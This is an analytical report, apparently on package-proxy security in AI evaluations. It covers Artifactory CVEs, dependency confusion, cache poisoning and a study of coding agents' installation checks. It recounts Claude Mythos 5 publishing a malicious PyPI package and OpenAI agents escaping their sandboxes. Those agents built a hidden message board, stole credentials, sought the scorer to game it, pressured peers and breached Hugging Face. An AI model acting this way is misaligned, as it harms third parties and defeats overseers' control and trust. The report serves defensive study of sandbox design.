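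The advisory dates are also only a rough guide to when JFrog fixed the faults. JFrog published CVE-2026-65618 on 27 July and listed 7.133.6 as the repaired version. For other faults published that day, the repaired version in the same series was 7.133.27. JFrog had evidently fixed CVE-2026-65618 in an earlier release, so customers who upgrade only in response to advisories would have stayed exposed until July.

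Both the old and the new counts are too low. JFrog's *Artifactory Fixed Security Vulnerabilities* includes older faults that never received a CVE number. One, which JFrog rated Critical, let logged-in users deploy files from other sources without permission. On 26 October 2026, JFrog fixed several more high-severity problems and withheld the details to give customers time to upgrade. The list is good evidence of the kinds of fault a proxy can have, but only weakly indicates how their number has changed.

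### Why a Medium fault can undo the boundary

The ratings are based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each vulnerability a base score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, those from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and those of 9.0 or above are Critical. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65924* (2026), from Croatia's national computer emergency team, gives the Terraform fault 6.5, a score that AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-65924 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) attributes to JFrog. The Cargo fault also scores 6.5, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65923* (2026) gives 6.8 for request forgery in the handling of Ansible, a tool for configuring servers, so all three faults are Medium.

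The 6.5 is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

- Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

The 0.56 represents a high loss of confidentiality, with no effect on the integrity or availability of the server. The last four factors represent an attack that works over the network, has low complexity, requires low privileges and needs no action by another user. This version of the formula applies when the scope is unchanged, meaning the damage stays within the vulnerable component.

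That assumption does not suit a sandbox, because the damage is to the sandbox's network boundary, and Artifactory itself may be unharmed. Changing only the scope raises the score to 7.7 (High). CVSS also lets users adjust a score for their own environment. An evaluator who changes the scope and marks confidentiality as especially important gets 9.8 (Critical), the same as the base score of CVE-2026-82329, the only Critical fault in the table.

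JFrog's Medium rating is a base score, which deliberately leaves out local circumstances, and a vendor can't know every customer's network. The rating may be reasonable for an ordinary company. An employee who makes the proxy fetch a public web page could have opened that page in a browser, so the main gain is access to internal services. An agent without internet access also gains access to the public web, so it is a mistake to use the unadjusted base score when deciding what to repair first in an evaluation environment.

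An operator who fixed faults in order of severity would deal with 18 Critical and High ones before the Terraform and Cargo ones. Among the 18 is CVE-2026-68757, which lets someone with a valid response from the company's single sign-on system impersonate another user. An agent in a sandbox would not normally have such a response.

In OpenAI's incident, its agents used CVE-2026-66384 to store their own image under the name of a trusted benchmark image. JFrog rated the vulnerability Medium and described it as letting a logged-in user write outside the intended cache path for container images. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the substitute. If the system had started a target container from it, the agents' code would have run on the machine they were supposed to break into, and they could have completed the task without the intended exploit.

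A severity score also rates one fault at a time, while an agent can combine several. JFrog lists nine vulnerabilities as fixed in version 7.161.15, of which five are rated High, four Medium and none Critical. It still warned that the faults fixed in that version could together produce "a critical attack scenario". The ratings matter less to an operator who upgrades at once, and so gets all nine fixes, than to one deciding whether the upgrade can wait until the current evaluations finish.

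### JFrog's condition about anonymous access

JFrog limited its warning about combined faults to installations with anonymous access enabled, which lets people use the server without logging in. JFrog says this setting is off by default and does not recommend it for production. With anonymous access off, an attacker without a login could not use the Terraform fault. OpenAI mentions that parts of its Artifactory cache were readable without a login, so its server seems to have allowed some anonymous access.

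Turning off anonymous access does not protect the server from an agent if the evaluator has given it a login with the rights needed to exploit these faults. NVD's description of the Terraform fault covers any authenticated user and mentions anonymous access only as a further possibility. The Cargo fault requires read access, and the token fault, CVE-2026-65616, requires an ordinary account.

Some faults can also be exploited when the operator has disabled anonymous access. CVE-2026-42018 could still give a caller with no login an internal token for the anonymous user. CVE-2026-82329 is more serious. JFrog warns that it may let an attacker with no login obtain administrator rights under the default configuration. MITRE's *CVE-2026-82329* records active exploitation, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cites reports of attacks. To exploit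 an unpatched server, an agent would need only a network route to Artifactory, and every sandbox that installs packages through Artifactory has one.

### Other package proxies

These advisories all concern Artifactory, so they do not show how many similar faults exist in Nexus, devpi, Pulp or cloud providers' registries. A short list of advisories is weak evidence that a product is safe, since Artifactory's own list was short before July 2026. Other proxies could have the same kinds of faults, because any proxy that follows addresses from an index has to restrict them, and any proxy that reads metadata from packages has to parse untrusted files.

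Different products can also share faulty components. On 2 November 2026, JFrog replaced third-party software in Artifactory because of vulnerabilities in an HTTP/2 component and in dependencies for Go, Python and Java. Many other servers use these technologies. A proxy for a single format, with no accounts and no uploads, would have no user tokens to forge and much less code to attack, but it would still need an outbound connection to fetch packages on request.

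## How can an installation be routed to the wrong package?

Even a package proxy with no vulnerabilities can deliver the wrong package. An installation starts from a name, and the same name can refer to different files on different servers. Dependency routing determines which file the installer gets, so anyone who can influence it can substitute their own code. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 registered a package name it had found in a test's fictional setup instructions, and 15 real systems ran the malicious package it published.

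### How an installer and a proxy choose

Python's installer, pip, uses one package index by default, but users can add more. Companies often do this to combine their private packages with those on PyPI. With several indexes, pip searches them all and installs the highest version that satisfies the constraints, whichever index it comes from. Suppose a company keeps version 1.4 of a private package, billing-tools, on its own server. If a stranger publishes billing-tools 99.0 on PyPI, pip installs the stranger's package.

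A package proxy can move this choice to the server. The operator puts an internal repository and a copy of a public one behind a single address, which the installer treats as one index. If the proxy merges the two lists without filtering them, the installer finds versions 1.4 and 99.0 and again picks 99.0. It may also be unable to tell which repository each file came from. The single address makes installation safer only if the proxy has a rule for which repository may supply each package name.

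A package name and version don't identify a single file, because a release can contain several files for different systems. Someone with a stolen upload token could therefore add a malicious file to an old, trusted release, and some users who had pinned that version would install it. The PyPI Blog reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days and knows of no case in which attackers used this method.

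### Dependency confusion

In a dependency confusion attack, the installer chooses a public package over an internal one of the same name. Security researcher Alex Birsan made the method widely known in February 2021. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) recounts how he compromised Apple, Microsoft and other companies with public packages that had the same names as their private ones. In December 2022, the developers of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, disclosed a dependency confusion attack in which a public package with the name of their internal dependency torchtriton stole login keys and environment variables from people who ran the standard installation.

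The attack also works in reverse, when a malicious index outranks PyPI. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's tests, a project needs a package that exists only on an additional index, so the user has a believable reason to add that index. The same index also offers version 99.0.0 of pytest, a popular testing tool, and pip selects this over the genuine pytest on PyPI. Adding an index for one package therefore gives the index's owner influence over every other package in the installation.

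Giving each package name exactly one permitted source prevents dependency confusion. The proxy must never look for an internal name on a public registry, and the installation must fail if the internal repository doesn't have the package. A rule that tries the internal repository first and then a public registry is weaker, because the proxy will fetch from the public registry if someone deletes the internal package. Evaluators can often avoid the problem by keeping internal packages off the server that sandboxes use. They also need a network rule that blocks the sandbox from contacting any other index, since the agent can change the installer's settings.

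### The unregistered name in Anthropic's test

An unregistered package name can still be dangerous. Anyone can register it on PyPI and then control what people install when they follow instructions that mention it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes such a case. After OpenAI disclosed its own incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises against fictional targets, in environments from Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it online.

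In its run, Mythos 5 found a fictional company's setup instructions for new developers, which told them to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package under that name, wait for the company's systems to install it, and collect their credentials. In a longer assessment published in September, Anthropic is unsure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution but considers it plausible.

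Mythos 5 spent most of the run trying to open a PyPI account. It needed an email address, and most providers required a phone number, so it looked for a free number and then for money to buy one. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The agent first uploaded the package more than 1,300 actions after deciding to publish. It published three versions and was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

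The package ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner, itself a kind of sandbox for untrusted packages, exposed its credentials to the package, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the vendor's live database.

The best available figure for how long the package was online is less than an hour, which Anthropic gave on 10 September when it corrected its September assessment. The assessment first gave about 90 minutes, and noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* still repeats that figure. Anthropic had written "roughly one hour" in July, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) also gives about an hour. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically.

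In four of the other five runs, a name also led to the wrong target. Irregular had given a fictional company a name matching a real website's domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. Across the four runs, it obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In the sixth run, an internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It scanned about 9,000 other machines, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it identified the company as real.

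Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. This brought the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

### Did Mythos 5 know that the registry was real?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told it was offline. Mythos 5 had reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that the internet was simulated.

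By September, Anthropic no longer considered that explanation sufficient and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each action, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system, while the model in the original run had clearly done so for only three, about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged the possibility more often but continued about as often as before. When a line in the output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of the replays.

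A reminder to contact nothing outside the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A network rule doesn't become less effective as the run continues. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

### Which rule stops an unregistered name?

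An evaluator can limit the sandbox to an approved list of package names. A snapshot mirror does this automatically. A package proxy without such a list reports that a package doesn't exist until someone registers the name on PyPI, and then delivers whatever that person published. A release delay of even one day would have kept Mythos 5's package out, because PyPI removed it so quickly.

These rules protect whoever installs the package, but in Anthropic's case the sandboxed agent was the publisher. To prevent an agent from publishing to a public registry, the sandbox must have no route to the registry's account and upload services. If an exercise requires the agent to publish something, the designers can provide a stand-in registry inside the test network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that a cyber evaluation may by default connect only to the model's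 own API, and that evaluators must verify this before every evaluation. Any packages the evaluation needs must then already be inside the environment.

### Names that models invent

A language model can also recommend a package that has never existed. If it repeatedly invents the same name, an attacker can register that name and wait for users or agents to install it. Bagmar and Saraf cite Spracklen and colleagues' catalogue of 205,000 names that models predictably invent.

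It is less clear how often this happens when an agent sets up a project. Bagmar and Saraf tested seven models on a project that used the task-scheduling library Celery but didn't name the package in its documentation. All seven worked out the right name in every run. However, Celery is well known and its package has the same name as the library, so this result is weak evidence of how models handle obscure libraries.

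An approved list also blocks invented package names. Checking only that a package exists stops working once an attacker registers the invented name, so Bagmar and Saraf's checking program also flags any package first published less than 30 days ago.

### The wrong content under a trusted name

A package proxy finds its stored copy of a file by a key, which usually combines the repository, name and version. Until that copy expires, the proxy returns it without contacting the original source. In a cache poisoning attack, an attacker gets different content stored under the key, and the proxy serves it to everyone who requests the file before the copy expires.

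CVE-2024-6915, a 2024 flaw in Artifactory, allowed cache poisoning. BeyondMachines' *JFrog Artifactory repository manager vulnerability allows cache poisoning attack* rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and attributes it to improper input checking.

The image substitution at OpenAI, which used CVE-2026-66384, was also cache poisoning. OpenAI reports that the attempt began on 9 July 2026 and that the trusted name belonged to a container image for CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. A container image is the stored file system from which a container starts. The agents placed the substitute in an outside account and Artifactory fetched it from there, but OpenAI found no workload that ran it. The attempt was separate from the events that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

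Lutra Security's *Authenticated users may write data outside the intended Docker cache path* (2026), which reproduces JFrog's advisory, scores the flaw at only 5.3. The score is based on the assumptions that the attack is difficult, requires a login, and affects the integrity of data but not its confidentiality. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) records that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 27 August.

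To prevent cache poisoning, the proxy must store content only under the name of the source it fetched it from, and sandboxes must not be allowed to write to the store. A flaw can break these rules, as it did at OpenAI, so the harness should also request each image by its hash instead of its name. Evaluators can also keep benchmark images on a server that agents can't contact, since agents need to install packages but have no reason to reach the server that supplies their target.

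### How a routing failure changes a score

If a target at OpenAI had started from the substituted image, the harness could have recorded a success on a task the agent had bypassed. The score would then have overstated the skill the task was meant to test, because the agent had used a different one.

A poisoned cache can also change the results of agents that did nothing wrong. Suppose a model can normally solve 60 of a benchmark's 200 tasks (30%), including 12 of the 40 tasks that start from the same image. If someone replaces that image with one that exposes its secret to anyone, the model could pass all 40 and score 88 out of 200 (44%). If the replacement doesn't work at all, the score would fall to 48 (24%). In both cases, runs from before and after the substitution would not be comparable, though the same image name might appear in the logs throughout.

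Installing the wrong package can affect a score even if the package is not malicious. Bagmar and Saraf note that the outdated package sklearn gets about 1.7 million downloads a month from people who want scikit-learn. An agent that installs a useless package with a plausible name may fail a task it could otherwise have solved. An evaluator who looks only for security alerts would miss the error.

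### Can agents recognise bad setup instructions?

Routing rules would matter less if agents reliably noticed wrong names and untrusted indexes. In a July 2026 study, Bagmar and Saraf tested whether agents do. They built twelve small Python projects whose documentation, configuration or error messages would lead to an unsafe installation. They then asked each agent to set up the project, without mentioning security.

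The study covered nine combinations of coding product and model. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and Copilot CLI ran Opus and Sonnet. Codex CLI ran GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4-mini, while Cursor chose a model automatically. The study counted an agent as catching the problem only if it avoided or reported it before installing anything, because a malicious package may already have run by the time of a later warning.

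The table adds up the results for all nine combinations. It has thirteen rows because Bagmar and Saraf tested the untrusted index in two locations.

| Problem in the project | Runs that caught it | Combinations that caught it at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling in the instructions | 268 of 270 | 9 |
| Wrong separator, such as azurecore for azure-core | 217 of 270 | 5 |
| Misspelling in the dependency file | 270 of 270 | 9 |
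| Misspelling with a plausible explanation | 234 of 270 | 6 |
| Two project files that disagree on a name | 90 of 90 | 9 |
| List of 377 misspelled names | 44 of 90 | 3 |
| Dependency confusion through an added index | 55 of 90 | 5 |
| Untrusted index on the same machine | 17 of 90 | 1 |
| Untrusted index on an outside host | 30 of 90 | 3 |
| Untrusted index hidden in the dependency file | 25 of 90 | 1 |
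| Build file that redirects the installer | 30 of 90 | 3 |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 | 0 |
| Error message that recommends an unrelated package | 90 of 90 | 9 |

The agents were much better at spotting bad package names than bad package sources. They caught 92% of cases in the four scenarios with a single wrong name, but only 35% in the four that involve an added or untrusted index. The dependency confusion result may overstate how well they detected the attack, because agents that split the installation into separate commands did so to avoid version conflicts, not because they were suspicious. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that models' training data contains many warnings about misspelled packages, while an additional index usually looks like routine configuration.

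The product running the model also made a large difference. Opus caught the untrusted index on the same machine in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code but only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. Sonnet caught the index on an outside host in 0 of 10 runs in Claude Code and 10 of 10 in Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the difference for Opus to Claude Code's pause before it runs a command, and the difference for Sonnet to security guidance in Copilot's built-in prompt. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model will catch untrusted indexes as reliably in an evaluation harness as it does in a commercial product.

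Security prompts helped only with the problem they described. The three Codex models' detection rate for the hidden index was 0% without a security prompt, 33% with a general warning, 87% with an instruction to verify names and sources, and 93% with specific rules about indexes. None of these prompts made the models reject a vulnerable version. Sonnet's detection rate for vulnerable versions rose from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10 when Bagmar and Saraf told it to check versions against known vulnerabilities.

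Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a program that checks names, sources and versions before Claude Code runs an installation command. It caught ten of the eleven scenarios they tried, missing only the misleading error message, which every agent had recognised. However, they tested it on the attacks they had designed it to catch. It also checks only pip commands, so an agent can bypass it by installing packages another way.

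The study used models available in June 2026, and newer ones may do better. But an evaluator can restrict the sandbox's network access to the evaluator's own package index, so that an instruction to install from an unknown index fails whether or not the agent recognises the danger. This doesn't protect against a misspelled name or a vulnerable version that the permitted index also offers, so the evaluator still has to control what that index contains.

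## What happened when agents under evaluation attacked OpenAI's package proxy?

On 8 May 2026, an agent at OpenAI tried and failed to escape its sandbox through the company's package proxy, Artifactory. Other agents had internet access through the proxy by 26 May and administrator rights on it by 26 June. OpenAI rebuilt the server after the agents' activity crashed it on 4 July, but the new server was still connected to the internet and still accepted requests from the sandboxes. Agents escaped through it on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and announced it the next day.

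### From a missing file to administrator rights

The first attempt came during a training run, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive but had no internet access in its sandbox. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. Artifactory was one of the few things the agent could reach, so the agent tried to make the server send requests to the internet on its behalf. This failed but left a file on the server. OpenAI later found that agents had first written a file there on 20 April.

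On 12 May, another agent in training could not get a protein database file it needed. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Starting the next day, other agents probing the server found such notes and added their own, using the shared credential they had for installing packages.

By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through a server-side request forgery flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information from these notes. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload misused a different service, the web cache that let them read internet content. They found login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, used them to create a repository, and set up a small application on Hugging Face that fetched web pages for them. OpenAI has no evidence that this misuse contributed to the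 July break-in. Two of the services OpenAI had approved for its sandboxes therefore gave agents more access than intended.

On 11 June, OpenAI began training the model that would carry out most of that break-in, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which bases the date on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had designed to be highly persistent and never planned to release. During training, it could use Artifactory and read the notes that earlier agents had left there.

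On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation exploited a flaw in Artifactory's token checks to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. They created two administrator accounts and installed plugins that let them run commands on the server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The activity continued for another week, until it made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July.

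### The rebuild and the second escape

On 5 July, responders investigating the outage found the unauthorised account, repositories and plugins. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July with an empty cache, so the old messages were gone. OpenAI blocked the functions the agents had used to become administrators, restricted the requests agents could make, and removed the shared credential from new workloads. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed that day. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

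At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, when the rebuilt server had been running for just under 47 hours, agents reached the bug tracker of Chromium, an open-source browser project. OpenAI attributes this second escape to a zero-day in Artifactory, a vulnerability the software's maker did not know about when it was first exploited. Agents had a new message board by that afternoon.

On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One tried to connect to the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so it went through Artifactory instead. Agents also took over an application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal was running on the open internet. This gave them a machine outside OpenAI where they could run scripts and send types of requests that Artifactory could not. The next day, an agent found 14 working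 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.

Agents then ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions. The agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that appear to relate to ExploitGym and CyberGym. Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, still describes the attacker's model as unknown.

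### Detection and the first response

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool reported unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, and the agents did some of their worst damage to OpenAI in those five and a half hours. They read 956 secrets from a cloud store, took control of a machine that ran Artifactory, and created a privileged workload in the cluster around it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors.

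On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems, which suggested to both companies that they were investigating the same incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, emphasises that OpenAI was unaware of the breach for a week.

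OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. The company then blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off outbound traffic from its research containers, and removed Artifactory from that environment. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main research model.

### What each control stopped

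| Control | What it was meant to stop | What it did stop | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container around each run | An agent reaching the host machine or other runs | Direct contact between runs, as far as anyone has reported | Runs could meet on the shared package server, and two agents took over the virtual machine around their sandbox |
| Network block | Connections from a sandbox to the internet | A direct attempt on 9 July | It did not cover requests that Artifactory sent for the agents |
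| Package proxy | Direct contact between sandboxes and public registries | Three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July | Flaws let agents choose the destination and, later, run code on the server |
| Credentials | Use of Artifactory beyond a workload's permissions | Attempts to become administrator again on 9 July | The shared credential allowed writing, and agents obtained or forged administrator tokens on 26 June and 13 July |
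| Alerts | Harmful activity continuing unnoticed | The first compromise on 5 July and the second on 19 July, both late | Staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June, and the second escape went unnoticed for eleven days |

The network block worked as designed. On any day of the incident, it would probably have passed a test in which someone tried to open a website directly from a sandbox. But the network block and the separation of runs both depended on Artifactory, so one faulty server could defeat both.

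Alerts were the only control in the table that did not depend on Artifactory working correctly. The alert on 27 June, less than a day after agents became administrators, led responders to the right explanation. OpenAI could have prevented the following week of activity by stopping the evaluation then, even without knowing about the vulnerability.

### The agents' message board

On the new board, agents wrote their messages in folder names, which required only the permissions needed to install packages. Wijk and colleagues traced the main board to one agent, which had concluded that its ExploitGym task was impossible because the assigned flaw could not affect anything that would reveal the flag. It had also noticed other agents' downloads in the shared cache, so it asked them for ideas. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

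The board let work continue after a run ended. The first agent passed its notes to a newer one that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newer agent became a coordinator and, during its active periods, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Agents also shared credentials and attack methods, so a discovery by one could help hundreds of others.

Some of their experiments required more than one agent. An agent can't normally see how its answer is scored, because its run ends when it submits. Several agents therefore left behind scripts that would report to the board when the scorer read their files. Others agreed to disable the program they were supposed to attack to find out whether the system would replace it with an easier version, even though disabling it would almost certainly make them fail. Coordinators looked for volunteers with little budget left and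 sometimes pressured them.

The agents developed rules for asking others to wait or to veto a plan. On 13 July, they began to sign some messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. These arrangements often worked badly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead. In another case, agents overwrote a shared file although its owner had told them to wait.

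### How many agents took part, and how well is this known?

Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority found the board. But of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. JFrog estimates that the whole chain of events used 3 million GPU hours.

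Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 agent transcripts as well as the contents of the board. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. Their review did not cover the earlier training runs, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their findings, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

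The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. About 7% of the transcripts also contained faked tool calls, though only in small tests. The participant count is still fairly reliable because Wijk and colleagues could trace a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. They estimate that their data covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Their findings about motives are less certain because they depend more on the analysis agents' judgement.

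### The tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

A task that no model has solved may still be possible. However, Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's designers believe 30 to 40% of the targets, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, cannot be exploited through the assigned vulnerability. That is well above 198. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so an agent could get credit for an impossible task by capturing the flag another way.

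The agents did not know this. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out from public information how the benchmark generates its flags, and could have submitted correct answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days looking for a way to fool this nonexistent check, and many hoped to find details of it at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that this work did not improve their scores.

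Stealing the test's solutions was only part of the motive for the break-in, although OpenAI and Hugging Face had both first described it as the aim. Wijk and colleagues had their analysis agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysis agents found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89, and judged the scorer to be the main motive in about 60. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

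The unsolved tasks gave agents a reason to look for another way to succeed and more time to find one. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked on a task. Removing impossible tasks would probably have reduced the number of attacks, but finding them all in advance is hard, because proving that a vulnerability can't be exploited may be as difficult as exploiting it. The incidents in May also began with impossible tasks, which were impossible only because of a missing file or a blocked link. A large set of tasks will always contain some mistakes like these, so a sandbox has to be secure even when the agent has no legitimate way to succeed.

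### Why the July repair did not hold

The repair of 5 and 6 July dealt with what responders had found on the server. It closed the route to administrator rights, removed the credential that agents had used, and deleted their messages. Because agents still needed packages, the new Artifactory server continued to accept their requests and was still connected to the internet. Agents could also still write to its storage without logging in, by creating folders. They needed one more unknown flaw to get out, and many remained. Willison noted that a single later release of Artifactory credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws.

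Responders may have treated the incident as the compromise of one server because they lacked information that others in the company had. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. An internal team had observed both the board and forbidden internet access in late May, and the responders of 27 June had recognised the board and the use of Artifactory to reach other systems. Anyone with both reports would have found it much harder to conclude that blocking one fault was enough to resume testing.

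Emptying the cache also could not remove what the research model had learned. It had trained while the first board and the internet access existed, and OpenAI believes this reinforced its habit of looking for improvised ways to communicate. The agent that started the main board in July did not know about any earlier board and came up with the idea itself. An operator who rebuilds a server after such an incident therefore has to expect the same model to try something similar.

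On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a stolen signing key in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read, and used it to make themselves administrators. Agents had stolen the key on 13 July, a week after OpenAI switched to a server with an empty cache. It was still there on 19 July because OpenAI did not yet know about the second compromise. These dates suggest that *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) is wrong to blame the cleanup after the first compromise for leaving the key behind.

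### JFrog's claim of a repair in under two days

JFrog writes that OpenAI had a "fully patched system" within two days of "the first security event", and cites this as evidence that fast repair is now the most important part of security. JFrog does not say which event it means, and the claim is hard to match to OpenAI's dates.

| Possible "first security event" | Time until the rebuilt server of 6 July |
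|---|---|
| Internet access through Artifactory, 26 May | 40 days |
| Administrator access, 26 June | 9 days |
| Outage, late on 4 July | A little over a day |

The outage is the only event that fits. In that case, "fully patched" can only mean that OpenAI had patched the faults it knew about, since agents got out through an unknown one on 8 July. Counting from the alert of 19 July doesn't help much either, because OpenAI wrote on 21 July that it was still working with the vendor on a patch.

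The agents had internet access for 40 days before OpenAI opened a security incident and for another 11 days before the alert that exposed the second escape, and a faster patch would not have shortened either period. JFrog's figure may still be a fair measure of how quickly the two companies acted once they had identified a problem.

### A failure of isolation, of alignment, or of both?

Horatau, a security engineer, considers the incident an ordinary failure of isolation. OpenAI put agents in separate containers but gave them all access to one service that was connected to the internet. He points out that designers of browsers and other modern sandboxes assume an attacker will eventually break the sandbox, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. In his view, much of what OpenAI presents as evidence of the models' abilities reflects both the models and a badly designed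 environment.

The evidence supports Horatau's explanation of how the agents got out. The first message board required no exploit, and the same server in the same position failed twice. His explanation also gives operators something they can fix without understanding why a model misbehaves. It explains less fully what the agents did next, because having internet access does not make an agent use stolen credentials against another company.

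Many agents knew they had gone beyond their task. One reasoned that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the test. A few refused to take part. OpenAI also describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then went ahead when a second agent posted its approval with a six-minute deadline. A better network boundary would have kept these agents away from Hugging Face without making them less willing to attack it.

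OpenAI blames both the models' behaviour and its own missing safeguards. It lists four patterns: cheating to get a reward, refusing to give up on impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Training had encouraged some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library it wasn't allowed to see. It exploited a flaw in the test interface to copy the original and received a positive reward. OpenAI also acknowledges that it ran these evaluations without the protections and reasoning monitors it used elsewhere.

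OpenAI's combined explanation is the most convincing, partly because the two failures were connected. The research model trained in an environment that included the faulty isolation of May and June, so agents could benefit from misusing Artifactory and have that behaviour reinforced. By July, OpenAI was testing a model with this experience behind the same kind of server. OpenAI's evidence for the effect of training comes from a retrospective review, which can't show how the model would have behaved if the sandboxes had been secure from the start. For anyone who runs evaluations, though, isolation has to come first, because the sandbox can't depend on the good behaviour of a model whose behaviour is still being tested.

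### What OpenAI left out

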